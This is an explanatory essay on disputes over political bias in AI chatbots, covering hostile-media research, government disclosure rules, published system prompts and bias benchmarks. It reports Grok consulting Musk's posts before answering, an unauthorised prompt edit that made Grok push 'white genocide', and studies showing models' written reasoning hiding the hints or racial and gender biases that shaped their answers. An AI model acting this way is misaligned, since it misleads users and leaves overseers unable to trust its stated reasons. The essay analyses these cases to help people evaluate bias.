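Psychologists have found that people on opposite sides of a conflict can each see the same news report as biased against their side. In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. People disagreed about how far Israel was responsible. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre. Sixty-eight of the students described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral.

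| Average response | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of the coverage (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

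Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations and found support for both. The first is that people who are sure their side is right will think a balanced report is unfair to it. The second is that the two camps disagreed about what the programmes contained, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references show. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the camps still rated the bias differently.

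Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. They may have noticed more of what the programmes left out. But they also tended to be more emotionally involved, and the study couldn't fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of emotion. Either way, a developer can't assume that better-informed critics will be easier to satisfy.

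The experiment does not show that the coverage was fair. The neutral students' average was closer to the pro-Israeli students' than to the pro-Arab students', but Vallone and colleagues warned against treating these self-described neutrals as a standard, because they might have leaned towards Israel without realising it. The more knowledgeable neutrals fell midway between the camps. A developer whose chatbot draws complaints from both left and right therefore can't cite those complaints as proof of balance, since mildly slanted answers could draw them too.

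The effect also does not appear in every dispute. Before the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues surveyed 160 voters by phone, and two-thirds thought the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw a slant, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. In follow-up studies after the election, when few participants still had strong feelings about it, supporters of Carter and Reagan showed no general tendency to see articles as hostile.

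Researchers have since found the effect many times, on subjects such as abortion and global warming. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a small to moderate effect. It also describes an experiment in which partisans saw hostile bias in an article on genetically modified food when they thought a journalist had written it, but not when they thought a student had. But content can matter more than the source. Kaufhold (2024) showed Fox News and MSNBC to a national panel of 1,332 people, and found that partisans saw hostility in the other side's content but not in the outlets.

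### Whether AI seems less hostile

If the supposed author affects how hostile an article seems, people might object less to an article they think a machine wrote. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* reports two experiments, with 408 and 789 Americans. Everyone read the same article, which gave three arguments for gun regulation and three against, under a byline naming a human journalist, an AI system or both. On a seven-point scale, readers who saw the AI byline rated the author's bias against their side 0.53 points lower in the first experiment and 0.38 points lower in the second than readers who saw the journalist's byline. Adding a human co-author removed most or all of this reduction.

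These experiments took place in September and November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot or heard politicians call one biased. More recent evidence suggests that the advantage is easy to lose. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

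Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data could bias it against their party's views. The strongest version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his $200,000 donation to help re-elect Biden. Both donations were real, so accurate facts about the same company could make it look hostile to either party.

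On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points among people who got no warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who got the strongest one. The share who fully reversed their view was 34% with no warning and 22% with the strongest. A general notice that AI systems may be biased, with no direction specified, had no detectable effect. People who read the strongest warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, which suggests that a developer can't count on further explanation to overcome the suspicion.

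The hostile media effect can't explain every perception of AI bias, though. Harrison (2025) reports a study in which both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning bias in language models' answers.

### Opposing groups often move together

This does not mean that people ignore evidence from the other side. The best-known support for that pessimistic view is a 1979 experiment, which Vallone and colleagues recount. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime, and their views moved further apart.

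Many later experiments have found the opposite. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* that people who disagree about an issue usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts when they receive the same information. The backfire effect, in which a correction makes people hold a false belief more firmly, has also been hard to replicate. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable sign of it.

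Experiments with AI fit this pattern. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT persuaded both Democrats and Republicans in the group that received no warning. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans used a standard version of ChatGPT, one with a liberal bias or one with a conservative bias. In both parties, people who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its bias than people who used the standard version. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* similarly reports that historical summaries a chatbot had written with a liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives towards more liberal opinions.

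These results are compatible with lasting accusations of bias, because they measure people's beliefs about the topic, not about the source. In the chatbot example, the answer "not X" lowers the first party's probability for X from 80% to 61% and the second's from 20% to 9%, so the gap between them narrows from 60 points to 52. But their estimates of the chance that the chatbot is biased, which were equal before the answer, are now 25 points apart.

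The example also suggests why a warning about bias weakens persuasion. If a warning had raised the first party's initial suspicion of the chatbot from 30% to 60%, the same answer would have lowered their probability for X only to 73%.

### Predictions with undisputed outcomes

The parties' estimates of bias diverged because they disagreed about X. If X is a prediction, such as "this candidate will win the election", they may later agree on whether it was true. Suppose the candidate loses, so "not X" was correct. An accurate chatbot had a 90% chance of giving that answer, and both parties now calculate the chance of bias as 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 32%. If the candidate wins, both get 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%. The 25-point gap disappears in both cases because their earlier opinions of X no longer matter.

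The gap closes only because the parties started with the same suspicion of the chatbot. In the earlier example of a bias test, a pass raised the critic's estimate that the system was impartial from 10% to 50% and the onlooker's from 50% to 90%, which left them as far apart as before. A second, independent test of the same strength would bring them to 90% and 99%. Further passes would narrow the gap but never close it, though the parties might stop arguing once it was small. But this works only if both accept that impartial systems are nine times as likely to pass as partial ones, and the parties in Acemoglu and colleagues' paper disagree about assumptions of this kind.

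A developer could apply this by having its system forecast several hundred races before an election. If the system gave 200 Republican candidates a 60% chance each and only 90 won, instead of the expected 120, both parties could see that it had overrated Republicans. They might still disagree about why, because polls can miss in the same direction everywhere in one year, and an impartial system that relied on them could make the same error. Forecasts from several elections would be better evidence.

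Checking COMPAS's predictions against later arrests would not settle a dispute about its bias, because a party that distrusts the police does not accept a new arrest as proof of reoffending. Many of the questions on which people accuse chatbots of bias, such as whether abortion should be legal, have no outcome to check an answer against. A good record of forecasting elections is only weak evidence about a system's answers to those questions, since a developer that wanted to slant its system would have most reason to do so where nobody could check the answers.

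## What publishing the method can and cannot show

When there is no outcome to check an answer against, critics can still ask how the system came to give it, and the developer can respond by publishing its method. Premise (4) of the sceptical argument, that this settles neither the dispute about criteria nor the dispute about facts, is largely right. But publication can settle some narrower disputes, depending on what the developer publishes.

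### What a developer can publish

| Published item | Accusation it could refute | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | The developer invented a rule on the spot to protect one side | Whether the model follows the policy |
| System prompt | The developer told the model to favour one side | What the model learnt in training, and whether this is the prompt in use |
| Training data | The developer left out one side's newspapers | What the model made of the data |
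| Training procedure | The developer rewarded answers that flatter one side | Whether the people rating answers had leanings of their own |
| Weights | The model behaves well only when the developer is watching | Why the model answers as it does, and whether the public product is the same model |

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. Anyone with the hardware can run published weights and question the model in private. But nobody can identify a political preference by reading the numbers, as they could by reading a written rule.

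Leading developers publish much less than this. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5's training data, which mentions "diverse datasets" and information from the internet, partners, users and human trainers. A critic can't tell from this whether any particular newspaper was included. According to Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published system prompts for its most advanced models by November 2025, while xAI had done so regularly.

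### Disclosure as a condition of sale

The US government now requires some disclosure from companies that sell it language models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Russell Vought, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply them in memorandum M-26-04 that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles from Trump's order:

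- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, except where users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

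The exception at the end of the second principle allows a developer's model to be slanted if users can easily see the slant. The FTC would similarly treat steering as deception only when a company hides it.

At the minimum level, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document (a model, system or data card), user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these has to include the system prompt or the results of a test for political bias. Hickok objects that the memo also sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so vendors can fill them with generic answers. She notes that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

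An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for enhanced disclosure. This can include:

- system prompts, especially instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- steps in training that affect how factual the answers are
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the vendor's own bias tests and how it ran them
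- changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules
- changes made by a reseller that did not develop the model

Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. Without the weights, agencies can still question a model, but they can't examine its internal workings.

Both levels of disclosure inform only the administration's own agency, so a Democrat who suspects that the administration prefers models that flatter it learns nothing from them.

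### When accuracy and neutrality conflict

Vought says in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. He gives no example of the two conflicting, but such cases are easy to find. A government chatbot asked who won the 2020 election can either answer accurately or take no side on a result Trump still contests.

The memo forbids only judgments that a developer builds in intentionally, which reduces the conflict. A developer that trained its model to be accurate could say it never made a partisan judgment. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is stricter because it covers behaviour as well as intent. It bars a system's default answers from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology,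 or viewpoint".

Suppose a model checks 100 claims from each of two parties, and 30 of the first party's claims and 10 of the second's are false. A perfectly accurate model rejects only the false claims, which systematically disfavours the first party. To reject 20 from each, it would have to accept 10 of the first party's false claims and reject 10 of the second party's true ones. The clause requires both principles and does not rank them. The first party would probably also dispute the base rate, meaning how many of the claims are false.

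Four groups opposed to the rules, including the privacy organisation EPIC (2026), warned that undefined standards of neutrality could make the government's models less accurate. They also feared that if the government could write its own benchmarks for an undefined standard, it could push developers to suit whichever administration was in power.

### How agencies applied the memo in 2026

The Energy Department issued its clause in May. Contractors must test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible. On request, they must give the department a summary of the results and describe any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. They must also warn the department before making changes likely to affect neutrality. The department can withhold payment or end the contract if a contractor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem. The clause leaves out the department's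 management and operating contracts because the department found research too complex to cover in the first version.

By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its final AI contract clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately. But the government keeps the right to run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

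The Pentagon issued its guidance a day later. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance consists of templates, which each part of the department can adapt to the risk of a particular purchase. Complying with the White House's rules is mandatory, but staff choose which disclosures to request.

A vendor may have to describe its system prompt to one agency and not to another. Hickok worries more that vendors mostly evaluate themselves, and that agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". When she wrote in March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok, although a coalition that included her organisation had complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral.

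### What xAI's published prompts left out

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025, after someone had changed one without permission. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" on X, even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. In the statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reprints, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible had got around xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

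Two months later Grok 4 came out, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject and a note that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

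The system prompt did not mention Musk. For controversial questions that needed a search, it instructed Grok to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders", which is nearly the opposite of what Grok did. Willison got this text by asking Grok for it, and thought it was probably genuine because Grok repeated it so readily. His best guess was that the model had connected the fact that xAI built it with Musk's ownership of xAI, and so treated Musk's views as a guide to its own. When he changed the question from whom Grok supported to whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

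xAI's explanation was similar. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI first added a comment to the prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". It then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

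The published prompt could therefore help refute the accusation that xAI had told Grok to consult Musk, but not the accusation that Grok did so. The habit seems to have come from training, about which xAI had published very little. It had not released a system card for Grok 4, and even a detailed card might have left out a habit that xAI's staff had not noticed.

The published prompts also seem to have been incomplete. That same July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, didn't find this line in the history of the published prompts. He thought this was because xAI updated the public copy by hand, and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically.

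A published prompt also goes out of date. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, listed the prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025. xAI had released new models in those ten months, so it had probably changed the prompts and stopped publishing the changes.

### One method chosen from many

Even if a developer publishes a complete and accurate account of its method, critics can still ask why it chose that method over another. Cryptographers have studied this problem closely because people who set encryption standards often have to choose numbers that everyone else will rely on.

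Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the internet's traffic using the points on a curve, and most people use one of a few standard curves. Someone who secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could propose one of those curves as a standard and read other people's messages. To avoid suspicion of this, designers often derive a curve from a source that looks innocent, such as the digits of π. Because nobody can change π, the curve seems safe from tampering too.

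*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), known as the BADA55 paper, shows why this doesn't follow. It assesses how far an attacker could sabotage a standard under different rules for what the public will accept. A designer who starts from π could as easily have started from *e* or the square root of 2, and must also choose how many digits to use, which function should scramble them, and what to do when an attempt gives an unusable curve. Ten reasonable options at each of six steps make a million methods, and each one, seen alone, looks as if the designer had no choice. An attacker who tries them all has about a 63% chance of finding at least one curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million, and can then publish the method that produced it with a sensible reason for every step. The paper demonstrates this kind of manipulation with curves whose derivations look innocent but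 whose constants contain the string "BADA55".

The same thing can happen with a published bias test. In the first section's example, an impartial system passed a test 90% of the time and a partial one 10% of the time, so a pass raised a critic's estimate that the system was impartial from 10% to 50%. Now suppose the developer can choose among 20 such tests, with different questions or scoring rules, and publishes only one that its system passed. If the results are independent, a partial system passes at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time:

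1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An impartial system almost always passes at least one test. The published pass should then raise the critic's estimate that the system is impartial only from 10% to about 11%, even though the developer described the test completely and accurately. The critic needs to know how many other tests the developer could have published. The 29 teams in the red-card study used 21 different combinations of controls, so for a real question this number can easily be large.

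### Where the NIST seeds came from

The best-known suspicious numbers in cryptography were published without an account of how they were chosen. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of curves, each derived from a number called a seed. A scrambling function turns the seed into a value that fixes part of the curve's equation. This prevents anyone from choosing a curve first and working backwards to a seed, but someone could still try seeds until one gives a weak curve. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), gave no explanation for them.

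People had good reason to be suspicious, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). According to the most popular story about the seeds, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made them by scrambling a joke sentence about himself and a colleague, and later forgot the wording.

In October 2026 Anthropic's model Claude traced the seeds to a standard random number generator. Someone had started it from the computer's clock and taken 20 bytes at a time until the bytes gave a usable curve. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, checked this with his own program and lists the results in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). For P-256, one of the curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and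 the seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

Publishing the method lets outsiders calculate a limit on how much anyone could have manipulated the result. Suppose the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so it would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The main attack that experts had proposed needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many, so Valsorda considers that attack completely ruled out.

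Someone with a billion options could still find a curve with a one-in-a-million weakness. The evidence against such sabotage is mostly older. Valsorda cites the argument of two cryptographers, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, that so many years of public research would probably have uncovered any weakness the NSA could have exploited. Whoever ran the program is also much more likely to have used the current time than to have searched two years of timestamps for one that produced a weak curve.

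About half of the seeds that passed every known check never appeared in a standard, including one that came before P-256's seed in the same run. Valsorda and others looked for a rule that would exclude these seeds and found none that fitted. The omission remains unexplained, though a bug in the 1997 software is one possibility.

The reproduction is convincing because nobody has to trust the NSA or Anthropic. Anyone can run the program and compare its output with the seeds that NIST published in 2000. But it settled only where some numbers came from, and accusations of bias rarely depend on such a narrow question of fact. Even if someone could regenerate a chatbot's answer exactly from its weights, prompt and random numbers, both sides could still disagree about whether the answer was slanted.

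### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, as Grok 4 did. The model generates this text too, and it can leave out what influenced the answer, so it may not fully disclose the method behind that answer.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave two models example questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

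Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the same idea to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

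If a model's reasoning mentions an influence on its answer only 25% of the time, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that there was no influence. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 50% chance that a user's stated party influenced an answer, and the model's reasoning does not mention the party. An uninfluenced model would never mention it, and an influenced one would leave it out 75% of the time, so the onlooker's estimate that the party had no influence should rise only from 50% to 57%.

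In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found an omission of this kind when they had models screen job applications. Once they added realistic details such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. For models whose weights were public, Karvonen and Marks could use the weights to find the internal signals for race and gender and remove them, which brought the gap below 2.5 points.

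*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with more encouraging results. The researchers separately asked models whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Some models gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions, making up different facts or reasons to support it. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, did it in only 0.04%. However, this test detects only contradictions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to mention the hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment. All these models are now old, and the rates vary too much between models and tests to predict a current model's rate.

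Written reasoning is more useful when it reveals an influence than when it doesn't mention one. The best evidence that Grok 4 consulted Musk was its search, an action rather than a description of its motives. An admission alone is much weaker evidence. When one user asked Grok 4 Heavy whether its system prompt told it to keep the prompt secret, it answered yes. Willison later added that a display fault may have hidden the prompt, in which case the instruction Grok reported did not exist.

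### The case for disclosure

Even an incomplete disclosure gives critics something to check. Because xAI had published a dated history of its prompts, Willison could see that the line it blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from that history. A specific public statement is also riskier to fake, since any employee who has seen the real prompt can expose it. Under a contract like the Energy Department's, a vendor that fails to disclose can lose its payment.

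Disclosure also makes it harder to hide the kinds of slant that are easiest to introduce. A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, and the change applies to every user at once. A complete and current history of the prompts would show, for instance, whether someone had rewritten Grok's instructions the night before it changed its answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. To be sure the history was complete, outsiders would need proof that the published prompt was the one in use. Cryptography may be able to provide that proof.

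A developer that publishes its real prompts but still wants to slant its model has to do it in training, which takes longer, involves more people and gives less precise control than changing a prompt. Critics who suspect this would have to look for the slant in the model's answers.

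## Testing outputs for political slant

Outsiders can question a chatbot without the developer's permission, so tests of its answers are common evidence in disputes about political slant. Every such test needs a standard for what counts as an unslanted answer. A popular standard is that a model should help both sides equally well, which a tester can check by sending the same request from each side.

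### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was then intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", so Anthropic had a commercial reason to look even-handed. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The tester picks a topic on which Americans disagree and writes two requests for the same kind of work from opposing sides. One might ask for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policies, and the other for an essay in favour of Republican ones.
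2. The model answers each request separately, without seeing the other.
3. A second AI model, the grader, compares the two answers using written criteria.
4. The tester repeats this for 1,350 pairs, which cover 150 topics and nine types of task, and averages the results.

The grader looks at three things:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
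- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. A model can be perfectly even-handed without ever acknowledging opposing views, for example by writing equally one-sided essays for both parties.

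Anthropic compared Claude with other companies' models under somewhat different conditions. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic had recently added instructions to Claude's system prompt to be even-handed about politics, and it acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions, although Gemini came first without any.

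Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 in evaluations that included bias. When most models score above 90%, the test can still identify a model like Llama 4, but it is little help in determining which of the others is least slanted.

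### A grader from the same company

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every model in the main analysis, including itself. It might have preferred answers that resembled its own. It might also have shared political assumptions with the models it graded, and so mistaken slanted answers for plain fact.

Sonnet 4.5 ranked Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, which gives some reassurance that it wasn't favoring its own model family. Anthropic also had other models grade a sample of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of judgments about whether a pair of answers was even-handed, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

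Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. If each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed mostly about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one said only that the issue was complex, or when both were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude graded such pairs as failures. These are the cases a critic worried about subtle slant would care about.

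AI graders may agree with each other because they share an assumption. Humans may agree less often because they really see slant differently. If so, the models' consistency hides a disagreement that matters.

The choice of grader can also change a score a lot. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four AI judges rated articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. A developer that wanted to advertise a high score could pick a lenient judge. But all four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. A comparison between two sources may therefore hold across graders even when the graders' scores differ widely.

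### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI had published its own evaluation a month before Anthropic. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five prompts each. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal version, through a neutral one, to an emotionally charged conservative version. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt asks about "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, another case of a company's own model doing the grading, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for bias of five kinds:

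- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one side when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer.
- **Political refusals:** declining to answer without a good reason.

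OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards differ in how they treat flattery. A model that told every user their side was right could do well on Anthropic's even-handedness measure, because it would treat both sides the same. OpenAI would mark it down for escalation.

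OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity the most. Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* objects that adding bias to a question changes the question, so prompts from the two extremes may not deserve similar answers. OpenAI can reply that it grades each answer against a standard and doesn't require the answers to match. But the objection weakens the comparison between liberal and conservative prompts. OpenAI's result could mean that the models are more susceptible to liberal rhetoric, or that OpenAI wrote more provocative liberal prompts.

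OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned a political question, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that a tenth of the political responses were biased. OpenAI says that the low figure partly reflects how rarely users send politically slanted queries.

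### What readers perceive

Westwood and colleagues had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. As mentioned earlier, Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-leaning bias in nearly all the models.

A model can score 95% on Anthropic's test and still look left-leaning to most readers. Many of the test's prompts tell the model which side to argue for, and a model may argue both sides equally well when instructed but lean one way when the user doesn't specify a side. Westwood and colleagues also found that language models were poor at judging whether people would see another model's answer as biased. This is a reason to doubt that AI graders can replace human readers, however well the graders agree with each other.

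Perceived slant also has weaknesses as a measure. Readers may see bias in an accurate answer because they disagree with it, as in the earlier chatbot example, or they may respond to its tone. Harrison reports that when the researchers told a model to take a neutral stance, users found its answers less biased and of higher quality. These answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". A developer might be able to reduce perceived slant by adding cautious phrases to an answer that still gives one side the better arguments.

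### Two tests that seem to conflict

In June 2026 the Washington Post found that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. Four months later, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that GPT wrote mostly balanced texts about the issues in Sweden's September election, and that Grok was the outlier.

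The table compares the five developers whose models appeared in both tests. Its figures come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and from the Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026). The Swedish columns count the issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced or supported the proposal without mentioning the other side.

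| Developer | Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: issues with mostly balanced texts | Sweden: issues with mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | 38 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 | 21 |
| xAI | 40% | 9 | 50 |
| Google | 7% | 43 | 27 |

Differences in model versions explain at most part of the conflict between the two tests. The Swedish researchers used an OpenAI chat model dated 5 May 2026, an older Gemini model than the Post's and a different Claude model. But both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to the Post, yet in the Swedish test it was not significantly closer to any one party than to the others.

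The tasks differed more. The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides of an argument. Bruinsma and colleagues asked for 77 kinds of writing, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts, and allowed up to several hundred words. In an independent rerun of the Post's test, removing the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's share of exclusively left-leaning answers from about 80% to 62%. Removing the rest of the Post's style instructions as well lowered it to 34%, and also excluding questions that pitted a popular position against a fringe one lowered it to 16%.

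The two tests also measured different things. The Post recorded whose arguments appeared in an answer, so an answer that presented both sides and then favoured the left would count as balanced. An AI grader still found at least a slight preference for the left in 73% of the rerun's last and most balanced set of answers. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded whether a text supported or opposed a proposal, regardless of which party proposed it. A model that supported both a wealth tax and lower income taxes would therefore be recorded as supportive, but not as left-wing or right-wing.

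To compare models with parties, the Swedish study converted each text to a number, from +2 for a text that gave only arguments in favour to −2 for one that gave only arguments against. Grok wrote 74 classifiable texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender:

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) ÷ 74 = −0.46

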